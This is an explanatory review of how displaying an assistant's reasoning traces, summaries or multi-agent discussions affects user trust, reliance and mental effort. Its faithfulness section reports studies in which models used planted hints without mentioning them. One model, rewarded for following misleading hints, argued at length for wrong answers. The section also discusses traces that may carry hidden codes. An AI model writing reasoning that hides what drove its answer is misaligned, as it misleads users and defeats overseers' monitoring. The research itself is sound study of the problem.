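# Showing an AI Assistant's Deliberation to Its Users: Effects on Trust and Mental Effort

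## What an assistant can show, and how trust and effort are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Many of these models now write a long working text before they answer, and some services have several models work on the same question and merge the results. The company that builds an assistant decides how much of this preliminary text users see. It can show only the answer, or add a one-line status message, a summary, or the full text. Researchers who study this choice mostly want to know whether a display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and how much effort it takes to use.

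### Where the text before the answer comes from

A language model works in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. The model uses all the text so far to compute the next token, adds it, and repeats. An ordinary chat model starts its answer with the first token it produces, while a reasoning model writes out its working first. It restates the question, tries an approach, checks a step, and sometimes begins again before answering. Every later token depends on that working, so the working can change the answer. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a shift from "answer directly" to "reason, then answer". Users first got models to do this by putting worked examples into their prompts, and developers later trained models to do it unprompted.

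The working is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It reads like someone thinking aloud, but this doesn't establish its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what produced the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, print a trace from the open model DeepSeek R1 solving an integral from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The trace contains a shortcut, a doubt about it ("But wait: Is that property always valid?"), a second derivation of it from scratch, and a closing remark about how to format the letter A. The paper also prints a reasoning summary, which a second model wrote under an instruction to stay below 250 words. The summary keeps the shortcut and the result but omits the doubt and the second derivation.

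A post-hoc explanation can look much like a summary but is produced differently. To get one, Palod and colleagues gave another model only the question and R1's answer, not the trace, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

Multi-agent deliberation uses several agents to answer one question. Each agent is a model, or one of several copies of the same model, with its own part of the job. The system splits the question into parts, each agent drafts something on its part, the agents criticise one another's drafts, and a leader combines what remains into a single answer. xAI's *Multi Agent*, a documentation page from the company behind the Grok assistant, describes a commercial version with either 4 or 16 agents. They specialise in tasks such as searching the web or analysing data, then discuss their findings before the leader writes the reply. Adding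 agents means paying for more tokens and waiting longer. By default, the software shows only the leader's answer and calls to tools such as web search, and hides the other agents' work.

### One question in five displays

In an invented example, someone with a headache asks an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) together. According to *Cautions with other medicines*, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the combination is safe, but nobody should take ibuprofen with a similar painkiller, such as aspirin or naproxen, without talking to a pharmacist or doctor.

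| Display | What the user sees | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "Yes. You can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. Follow the dose on each packet. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before adding aspirin or naproxen." | 24 words | 6 seconds |
| One-line progress report | "Checking whether ibuprofen and paracetamol interact" | 6 words | under 2 seconds |
| Reasoning summary | "The user asks about two common painkillers. Ibuprofen belongs to a group of anti-inflammatory drugs that also includes aspirin and naproxen; paracetamol does not. The usual warning concerns taking two drugs from that group together, so it does not apply here. The answer should still warn against adding aspirin or naproxen." | 51 words | 13 seconds |
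| Full reasoning trace | Opens: "The user wants to combine ibuprofen and paracetamol. Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory. Paracetamol isn't. Wait, which pair is the warning about?" It goes on in this manner through doses, aspirin and the wording of the reply. | about 600 words | 2½ minutes |
| Agents' discussion | Drafts from three agents, their objections, and the leader's decision | about 1,000 words | just over 4 minutes |

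Every display except the first also includes the 24-word answer, which adds six seconds of reading time. Any of the longer texts can also be an on-demand display, which stays closed until the user opens it.

In the agents' discussion, one agent might compare the ingredients and draft a reply saying that common painkillers mix safely. A second looks up official guidance and objects that the draft wrongly covers ibuprofen with naproxen. A third points out that some cold remedies already contain ibuprofen or a related drug. The leader limits the "yes" to the two medicines in the question, keeps the warning about aspirin and naproxen, and leaves out the cold remedies to keep the reply short. A user who sees only the answer would not learn about the cold remedies, which could matter to someone with a cold.

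The reading times assume a rate of 238 words a minute, the average for silent reading of English non-fiction that Brysbaert (2019) calculated in *How many words do we read per minute?* from 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so the 600-word trace would take them about two to three and a half minutes.

Six hundred words is short for a trace. *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates the quality of models' reasoning, reports averages from 503 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. That is very roughly 380 to 3,900 words, or 1.5 to 16 minutes of reading. Traces for maths questions can be even longer. Felder and colleagues cite a small version of DeepSeek R1 that averaged more than 15,000 tokens on such questions, which would take about 45 minutes to read.

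Twenty-four words, however, is short for an answer. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users had shared publicly, and the average reply ranged from 573 tokens on the search assistant Perplexity to 1,230 on ChatGPT. People may be more likely to share long replies, and the collection spans 95 languages, so converting tokens into English words is imprecise. Still, a typical "answer only" display in that collection would take roughly two to four minutes to read in full, about as long as the invented trace takes.

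People often do not read the full text. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked readers' gaze over model responses and found that they paid more attention to the early part than to the rest. The times in the table assume that someone reads every word of a display.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust, by a standard definition, is the attitude that a system will help its users in a situation of uncertainty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, uses this definition. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Palod and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate the statement "I trust the AI system's outputs" on a seven-point scale.

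Reliance is what the user does with the answer, whether they accept it, check it or reject it. Trust and reliance often move together, but not always. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The person with the headache may have doubts about chatbots and take both tablets anyway, because it is midnight and the pharmacy is shut. Another may trust the assistant and still ring a pharmacist, because a mistake would be serious. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted users' next messages in conversation records into accepting, checking and challenging, and they caution that these labels identify visible acts, not private trust. A user who moves on without comment counts as accepting, even if they then look the answer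 up elsewhere.

Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the answer. Suppose the question had been about ibuprofen and naproxen, and the assistant had still replied with a plain yes. Accepting would then be a mistake. That gives four cases:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

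Three rates come out of this table. *Acceptance of right answers* is the share of right answers that users accept. *Acceptance of wrong answers* is the share of wrong answers that they accept, in other words the rate of overreliance. *Overall accuracy of judgement* is the share of all answers, right and wrong together, that users put in the correct column. With *R* for the first rate, *W* for the second, and *p* for the proportion of the assistant's answers that are right,

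accuracy = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *W*).

The formula matters because a display can raise *R* and *W* together. For example, users might accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones before a display raises both figures by ten percentage points. They are then more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If half the assistant's answers are right, accuracy stays at 60%, correctly showing no gain. If 90% are right, accuracy rises from 68% to 76%, even though users' judgement has not improved. Palod and colleagues therefore gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. This makes the experiment less realistic, since the assistants most people use for everyday questions are not wrong half the time.

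The measure that Palod and colleagues call "false trust" is easily confused with *W*. False trust is the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong, while *W* is the share of *wrong* answers that users accept. Despite its name, false trust measures behaviour. It falls whenever the assistant improves, even if users behave exactly as before. If users accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, as in the example, false trust is 42% when half the answers are right and 7% when nine in ten are.

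The two-by-two table puts someone who already knew that the two painkillers mix safely in the same cell as someone whom the assistant's "yes" persuaded, a problem Raees and Papangelis discuss at length. To separate them, experimenters ask for a decision before the advice and again after it. They can then count how often people switch from a wrong decision to right advice, and how often they keep a right decision against wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this method. It measures influence more cleanly, but it also makes people think the question through before they see the assistant's answer, which hardly anyone does when they want a quick reply.

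Calibrated trust is higher when the answer is right and lower when it is wrong, so a user can have a lot of trust, or very little, without its being calibrated. "Calibration" also has a stricter sense. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten law-school admission problems with an AI's help and, after each one, rated their confidence in their own response on a 100-step slider. The paper computes two measures from these ratings. The first is the gap between confidence on right and on wrong responses, which shows whether people were more confident when they were right. The second, which the paper calls calibration, is average confidence minus the proportion correct. Someone who is 80% sure every time and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points and has a gap of zero. An equally accurate person who is 95% sure when right and 75% sure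 when wrong is also overconfident, but their confidence helps distinguish right responses from wrong ones. The Brier score combines both measures. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a person who always reports 50% scores 0.25.

### Measuring effort

Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task and its presentation demand of a person. The idea rests on the limits of working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can think about at once. Some of the load comes from the task itself, such as working out whether a drug warning applies. The rest, called extraneous load, comes from how the task is presented. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this term to long, unstructured traces, where readers have to organise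 the text while judging whether it is correct.

Researchers most often measure load by asking people to rate it. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, in 1988 at NASA's Ames Research Center. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, each person also weights the six by how much each contributed to the workload. By the count in *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used the index.

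Raw NASA-TLX scores from different experiments are often not comparable, because researchers use different versions of the form and different scales. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, kept only mental demand, effort and frustration and scored them out of 30, while Fernandes and colleagues report a score out of 100. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) also reports the criticism that a single combined score can obscure what caused the workload, so a dull task and a frantic one may get the same total.

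Other measures don't rely on self-reports. The simplest is time on task, though a long time can mean either careful checking or slow reading through clutter. Task performance helps distinguish the two, because extra time that leads to better decisions may be worthwhile. Eye tracking records how people read. Prajod and colleagues explain that researchers usually interpret a wider pupil as a sign of more mental effort, longer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) as a sign that the text there is harder to process, and more saccades (jumps between fixations) as a sign of searching and re-reading.

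These measures can give conflicting results within a single experiment. Fernandes and colleagues compared an answer alone, an answer with a summary, and a full trace with the answer behind a button. Average NASA-TLX workload scores were 43.9, 45.6 and 45.2, with no significant difference, but people with the full trace solved 5.5 problems out of ten, against 6.2 with the answer alone and 6.1 with the summary. Whole sessions averaged 43 minutes with the answer alone, 59 with the summary and 51 with the full trace. These times overstate how much longer people spent reading, because participants who saw a trace or summary also answered extra questions about it after every problem. The extra questions do not explain the drop in problems solved.

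Prajod and colleagues found a similar split with much shorter texts. They showed readers news articles with no note about the use of AI, a one-line note or a detailed one, and analysed data from 34 people. NASA-TLX scores and pupil size did not differ significantly. Fixation time and saccades rose with the one-line note, but not with the detailed one. They suggest that a brief label alerts readers to the use of AI without telling them what they want to know, so they look for more information. Participants always read the articles without a note first, which weakens the comparison between having a note and having none. Still, the results suggest that the shortest display may not take the least effort.

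Part of the explanation is timing. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) contrasts brain recordings, which follow effort from moment to moment, with NASA-TLX, which collects a single judgement afterwards, in which people mix how hard they worked with how productive the work felt. Readers who feel well informed by a trace could therefore give it a low workload rating even if it took them a long time to read. The experimental design also matters, because each participant in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues saw only one format and had no easier or harder one to compare it with.

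Effort ratings also depend on what people are rating. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated the traces themselves, not a whole session of problem-solving, and raw DeepSeek R1 traces did score higher than summaries on mental demand, effort and frustration. A low rating can also come from a reader who glances at the first lines of a 600-word trace and scrolls past the rest. That rating is accurate, but it doesn't measure the effort it would take to check the answer against the trace.

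## Why visible deliberation could help or hinder

Psychological theories give reasons to expect that showing an assistant's deliberation could either help or hinder users. The usual argument for showing the steps is that a reader who can follow them may find a mistake. But the steps take effort to read, and a reader can finish them feeling well informed without having checked anything. Most of these theories are older than AI assistants, so applying them to reasoning traces, summaries and agents' discussions takes some guesswork.

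### Making an answer cheaper to check

By 2022 researchers had repeatedly tried to reduce overreliance by having an AI explain itself, mostly without success. People who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers about as often as, or more often than, people who saw only the answer. One possible reason was that the mere presence of an explanation makes an AI seem trustworthy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people weigh effort against the risk of a mistake. They can do the task themselves, verify the AI's answer, or accept it without any effort. In this account, an explanation changes that choice only if it makes checking noticeably easier. In many earlier experiments it didn't, because following the AI's argument about a passage took about as much work as reading the passage.

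They tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit out of four, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. On grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the line made no clear difference to overreliance. On 50-by-50 grids it reduced overreliance, presumably because spotting a line that crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. Participants who instead got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") accepted wrong answers about as often as those who got no explanation.

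Two other changes to the experiment fit the account. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In a last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with its route as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted line in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

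A full reasoning trace is more like the written directions than the blue line, because the reader has to match each step to the question and nothing marks where the argument goes wrong. A summary takes less effort to read, but it helps only if it includes the faulty step. An agents' discussion could come closest to the blue line, since one agent's objection can identify the error, but only if the agents noticed the error and the reader finds the objection among a thousand words. On this account, the benefit of any of these displays should be largest for questions that are hard to answer and easy to check, such as a long calculation with one wrong sum. A trace would save little effort for someone asking about two painkillers, who could read the NHS page in about the same time.

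Effort can either reduce or increase overreliance. Fernandes and colleagues cite the maze experiments to predict that effortful explanations reduce inappropriate reliance, but in those experiments the written directions led to more overreliance than the highlighted line. In other research, making people wait or think before they see the AI's advice has reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret such measures as increasing the effort of accepting the advice, whereas a long trace increases the effort of checking it. Fernandes and colleagues hid the answer behind a button until the user had seen the trace, which may increase both kinds of effort.

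The maze results show what explanations can do under favourable conditions. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and participants had practised with feedback before the test. When an assistant's answer is wrong, its trace can contain an error that only an expert would notice, or no visible error at all. The account is also vague about how hard a task must be for explanations to help. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit in the medium mazes too, and when it did not appear, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. Without a separate measure of how much effort checking saves, that suggestion could account for almost any null result.

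### What extra text does to working memory

Checking also competes for working memory with everything else on the screen. Sweller (1988) gave the first full statement of cognitive load theory in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving*. He argued that students learn little from solving conventional problems because searching for a solution takes up the capacity they need to learn the underlying pattern. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) review the decades of research that followed in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*. Designers can reduce extraneous load, but intrinsic load, the load of the task itself, depends on the material and on what the reader already knows. A fluent reader of English takes in the word "characteristics" as one unit, while a beginner has to assemble it from unfamiliar shapes. Similarly, a nurse can read "anti-inflammatory" without effort, but another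 reader may have to stop and work it out.

The theory allows that extra text can sometimes help. Beginners in algebra can learn more from studying a fully worked solution than from solving the same problem, because they can follow the steps instead of searching for them. A tidy summary of the assistant's deliberation could help a reader in the same way. A raw trace is a poor worked example, because the reader has to separate the abandoned attempts from the steps that led to the answer.

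Two other effects count against displays. The split-attention effect appears when learners have to combine pieces of information that make no sense alone, such as a geometry diagram and a list of solution steps printed beside it. An agents' discussion creates this problem because the reader has to remember the first agent's draft while reading the second agent's objection, and then work out which of them the leader accepted. The redundancy effect appears when each piece already makes sense alone. In one experiment, learners who saw only a diagram of blood flowing through the heart and lungs did better than learners who also got a text describing the same flow, because the second group spent effort discovering that the two matched. The 24-word painkiller answer makes sense alone, so a summary that reaches the same conclusion is partly redundant, and a discussion in which three agents agree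 is even more so.

These predictions depend on the user's expertise. Worked examples that help beginners often have no effect on experts or hinder them, so the same summary of an assistant's deliberation could help a patient but slow down a pharmacist.

Much of this may not apply to a quick question. Sweller and colleagues stress that load effects typically disappear when the material is simple, and whether two tablets can be taken together is a fairly simple question. The theory also concerns learning, which researchers usually test afterwards, whereas someone with a headache wants to make a decision. In addition, many of the classic experiments never measured load. Researchers used the theory to design a way of teaching, and if students learned more, they took that as support for the theory.

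Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025) applied the theory directly to AI assistants in a small experiment, *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*. They gave 96 people explanations that either appeared automatically or opened on request. Explanations on request imposed less extraneous load, and lower load was associated with higher trust and better performance in data analysis. This favours on-demand displays, at least for people analysing data.

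### Feeling that one understands

Users may also feel more confident after reading an assistant's deliberation without having checked any of it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on who is most prone to the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain the items. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to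 cook pasta, and the illusion was most robust for things whose workings they could see.

A reasoning trace appears to show a mechanism. By analogy, a user who has watched the trace scroll past may feel able to explain why the two painkillers mix, and may also feel that they know how the assistant reached its answer. A summary could strengthen the first feeling because it gives a complete causal story in about fifty words. A discussion between agents could strengthen the second because a draft, an objection and a decision look like parts of a mechanism.

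This extends the original finding, since Rozenblit and Keil's participants already had the illusion and lost some of it by trying to explain. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues for the extension on the grounds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. If so, a longer explanation is unlikely to dispel the illusion. Having people explain something themselves works better. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon exposes the illusion about unrelated ones. Fernandes and colleagues therefore recommend that assistants ask for the user's own reasoning before showing the model's, though this demands a lot of effort from someone who wants a one-line reply.

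Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth, often without noticing, so good prose makes a false statement somewhat more believable. A second model writes the summaries to be readable, so they should make users more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The effect of traces is harder to predict. Fernandes and colleagues expected the longest display to produce the most trust, partly because of fluency, but a text full of restarts and second thoughts is not easy to read. In a discussion between agents, disagreement might unsettle readers, though the final agreement might reassure them.

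The results of that experiment only partly fit the fluency account. Summaries raised trust above the level for answers alone. A statistical analysis linked people's overestimates of their own scores to how pleasant they found the interface, not to how much they trusted it. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fluency. But people overestimated their scores most with the full trace, which should be the least fluent of the three displays. The full traces also came from a different model, so format may not be the only cause of the larger overestimates.

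### The case for a middle amount

A moderate amount of text looks attractive if too little prevents checking and too much tires readers. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an early experiment behind this idea, which did not involve language models. The experiment grew out of a university course in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but they were upset again when the instructor published the original marks next to the corrected ones.

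Kizilcec recreated these stages in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Each of the 103 students in the analysis saw one of three displays, assigned at random. The short one showed the grade with a note that it came from their peers (39 students). The middle one also noted that a statistical procedure had corrected for biased and inaccurate graders (34 students). The long one further listed the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them (30 students). Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. Students had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if they received a grade more than two points below the one they had given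 themselves.

| Display | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was disappointing |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointment was associated with lower trust among people who saw the short or long display, but not among those who saw the middle one. Kizilcec calls this initial evidence for a bell-shaped relation between transparency and trust. An article in the *Harvard Business Review* brought the idea to business readers.

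The table supports a narrower claim. On average across all students, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.42), and among students who got roughly the grade they expected, the middle display had the lowest score of the three. The bell shape appears only among disappointed students, and each average is based on only about 17 people, since the 103 students were split into six groups. Kizilcec tested the gap between satisfied and disappointed students within each display, but did not report a test comparing the middle and short displays among disappointed students. The displays also differed in more than length, because the middle text presented the algorithm as a correction for unfair graders and so reassured students as well as informing them.

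The experiment also does not show whether the trust was deserved, because the trust scores do not account for whether a student's grade was accurate. This matters for agents' discussions because, like the long display, they reveal the disagreement behind a single result. Someone who dislikes an answer and then sees that one agent objected to it will probably trust it less, which is good if the agent was right. Kizilcec's explanation for the findings is that people examine information closely when a result surprises them and hardly bother when it matches their expectations. If so, a user whose assistant has just wrongly confirmed what they already believed is unlikely to read a summary closely, so it would do little for them.

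### When a display pays

These theories disagree about the size of a few quantities, and a simple calculation shows how those quantities combine. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong. (In the accuracy formula above, *p* stood for the share of right answers.) Let *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *K* the cost of rejecting a right one. Using *W* and *R* again for the shares of wrong and right answers that users accept, the expected loss per question without a display is

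*p* × *W* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *R*) × *K*.

Suppose a display lowers *W* by *d*, because readers catch more errors, and lowers *R* by *f*, because they also reject more right answers. Reading it costs *c*. The expected loss becomes

*p* × (*W* − *d*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *R* + *f*) × *K* + *c*.

The display pays if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K* + *c*.

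The first example, in which all the numbers are invented, is a low-stakes question about how long to bake biscuits. The answer is wrong one time in twenty (*p* = 0.05), and a display lets the reader catch an extra 20% of wrong answers (*d* = 0.20) but makes them reject an extra 5% of right ones (*f* = 0.05). A spoilt batch costs £2, and the trouble of looking up the time elsewhere costs £0.50. Catching the extra errors therefore saves 0.05 × 0.20 × £2, or 2 pence per question, while the false alarms cost 0.95 × 0.05 × £0.50, or 2.4 pence. The display therefore costs more than it saves even before reading time is included. At £12 an hour, reading a 13-second summary adds about 4 pence, and reading a two-and-a-half-minute trace adds 50.

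Suppose a self-employed person asks whether a tax deadline applies to them. Missing the deadline means a £500 penalty, and rejecting a right answer means paying an accountant £40 unnecessarily. The assistant is still wrong one time in twenty. The table gives the average gain or loss per question for four displays.

| Display | *d* | *f* | Saved by catching errors | Cost of false alarms | Reading cost | Net |
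|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace that exposes errors | 0.20 | 0.05 | £5.00 | £1.90 | £0.50 | +£2.60 |
| Summary that omits most faulty steps | 0.05 | 0.05 | £1.25 | £1.90 | £0.04 | −£0.69 |
| Trace that makes wrong answers more convincing | −0.10 | 0 | −£2.50 | £0 | £0.50 | −£3.00 |
| Trace that makes all answers more convincing | −0.10 | −0.10 | −£2.50 | −£3.80 | £0.50 | +£0.80 |

With this much at stake, reading time hardly matters. The summary takes a twelfth as long to read as the first trace but still does worse, because it helps readers catch too few errors to make up for the false alarms it causes. Reading the first trace would be worthwhile for any penalty above £240.

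A negative *d* means the display leads people to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected, as the fluency account predicts. If *f* is zero or positive, such a display can never produce a net gain, and higher stakes increase the loss. With a £5,000 penalty, the third display would lose £25.50 per question.

The display in the last row persuades users whether the answer is right or wrong, yet it still produces a net gain because the assistant is usually right and users were spending money unnecessarily on accountants. An instruction in bold type to accept the answer would have the same effect without the reading. The gain would become a loss of £1.90 per question if one answer in ten were wrong instead of one in twenty.

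Experiments that measure acceptance of right and wrong answers can supply values for *d* and *f*, but the quantities are not independent. Skimming lowers *c* but probably also lowers *d*. Higher stakes may lower *W*, since the larger bonus in the mazes reduced overreliance overall, and a lower *W* leaves fewer errors for a display to catch. Reading during a wait that the user would have had anyway also lowers *c*, and visible effort may affect how people feel about waiting. An on-demand display lets users do a rough version of this calculation and open the text only when a mistake would have serious consequences. To do that well, they need some idea of *p* for that answer, and a confident wrong answer gives them little reason to look.

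## Does the displayed reasoning match what the model did?

A display can show where an answer came from, for example whether the model looked something up, guessed, or went along with the user's suggestion. It can also contain steps that the user can check. Either can help the user estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. A display that does neither gives the user no good reason to trust the answer more.

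A reasoning trace can misrepresent where an answer came from and still contain steps worth checking. If a user says they think ibuprofen and naproxen are fine together, and the model agrees because of that remark, its trace might contain only pharmacology and leave out the user's opinion. The trace would be unfaithful, but a reader who knows that both drugs belong to the same group could still find the mistake. Similarly, in the maze experiments, the highlighted route helped because people could see it cross a wall, however the simulated AI had produced it. A faithful trace can also end in a wrong answer if the model worked from a wrong dose. Faithfulness matters most to people who can't check the steps and have to judge the answer by how it seems to have been reached.

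### Hints that models used without mentioning them

In April 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on how often traces leave out something that influenced the answer. It tested DeepSeek R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiment was like slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student's written working mentions the note.

The researchers asked a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then compared its answers. Some hints were bland, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or invented metadata containing an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. The hinted option was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the model switched to the hinted option, the researchers took this as a sign that it had used the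 hint and checked whether the trace mentioned it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For the more troubling kind of hint, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't evidence of a complete one. The models also seemed to mention hints less often on harder questions, where showing the reasoning should otherwise be most useful.

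In a further test, Anthropic rewarded models during training for following misleading hints. The models learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. Often they argued for the wrong option instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a hint marks fish as the answer to a question about what raises cancer risk, and the model argues at length in its trace that fish does. Most patients, unlike a doctor, could not dismiss that argument without knowing about the hint.

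The set-up is artificial because users' questions rarely include leaked answers, though many include the user's own opinion. Anthropic also notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On tasks where a model needs to write out its reasoning, it may be unable to omit what affected its answer.

### Measurements on newer models

Both of those models date from early 2025, and results for later ones vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models that anyone can download and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. It also cites work in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. In Anthropic's experiment, similar training raised faithfulness at first, but the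 rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Better answers alone don't seem to bring more faithful traces.

Some of the variation comes from the measurement. Another model usually classifies whether a trace mentions the hint and relies on it, and two such classifiers can produce quite different rates for the same traces. Hint tests also work only on models that follow hints. Newer Claude models still do, though less often when the hint is wrong.

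Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided planted hints. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions, for example of a man in his forties with chest pain, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *B* their accuracy with it, the score is

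(*B* − *A*) / (1 − *A*).

Observers who improve from 75% to 80% correct gain 5 of the 25 points available, a score of 20%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and the conclusion was the same when observers saw traces instead of explanations. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. This counts against post-hoc explanations from a second model.

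Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so someone relying on the first explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

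Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer before it writes anything, so that the trace only justifies that answer. Researchers use hint tests to detect this. The model may also need the extra computation that writing more tokens allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the trace and checking whether performance suffers. Third, the wording may carry a hidden code, which paraphrasing the text should disrupt. Davies and Bearman reviewed company publications up to mid-October 2026 and found no leading developer that reported testing for all three. Anthropic's own scores showed less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, while OpenAI's results suggested that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful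 than an earlier model in some scenarios.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Even when the words of a trace influence what follows, readers may misjudge which words do. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple maths problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

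They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, and participants had to pick which one of four marked earlier sentences had influenced the target. As a clue, they also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were removed. In one trace, the model was working out how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the sentence that restates the numbers is a natural choice.

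Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Taking longer over a question did not help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right about 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on R1's traces and 21% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, which suggests that something in those traces drew readers to the wrong sentences.

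The experiment's result undermines the idea that users can see from a trace how the model got to its answer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can understand the argument or find a faulty step. The models had solved every problem correctly, so participants had no wrong answers to detect. Deleting the restated numbers probably made no difference because the model could still read them in the question, but a person checking the arithmetic would be right to look at them.

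### What a summary can lose

A reasoning summary can also omit information that the trace includes. The summary that Palod and colleagues printed, for example, left out the model's doubt about its shortcut. In a hypothetical case where a trace mentions the decisive influence 40% of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions, a reader of the summary learns of it 20% of the time.

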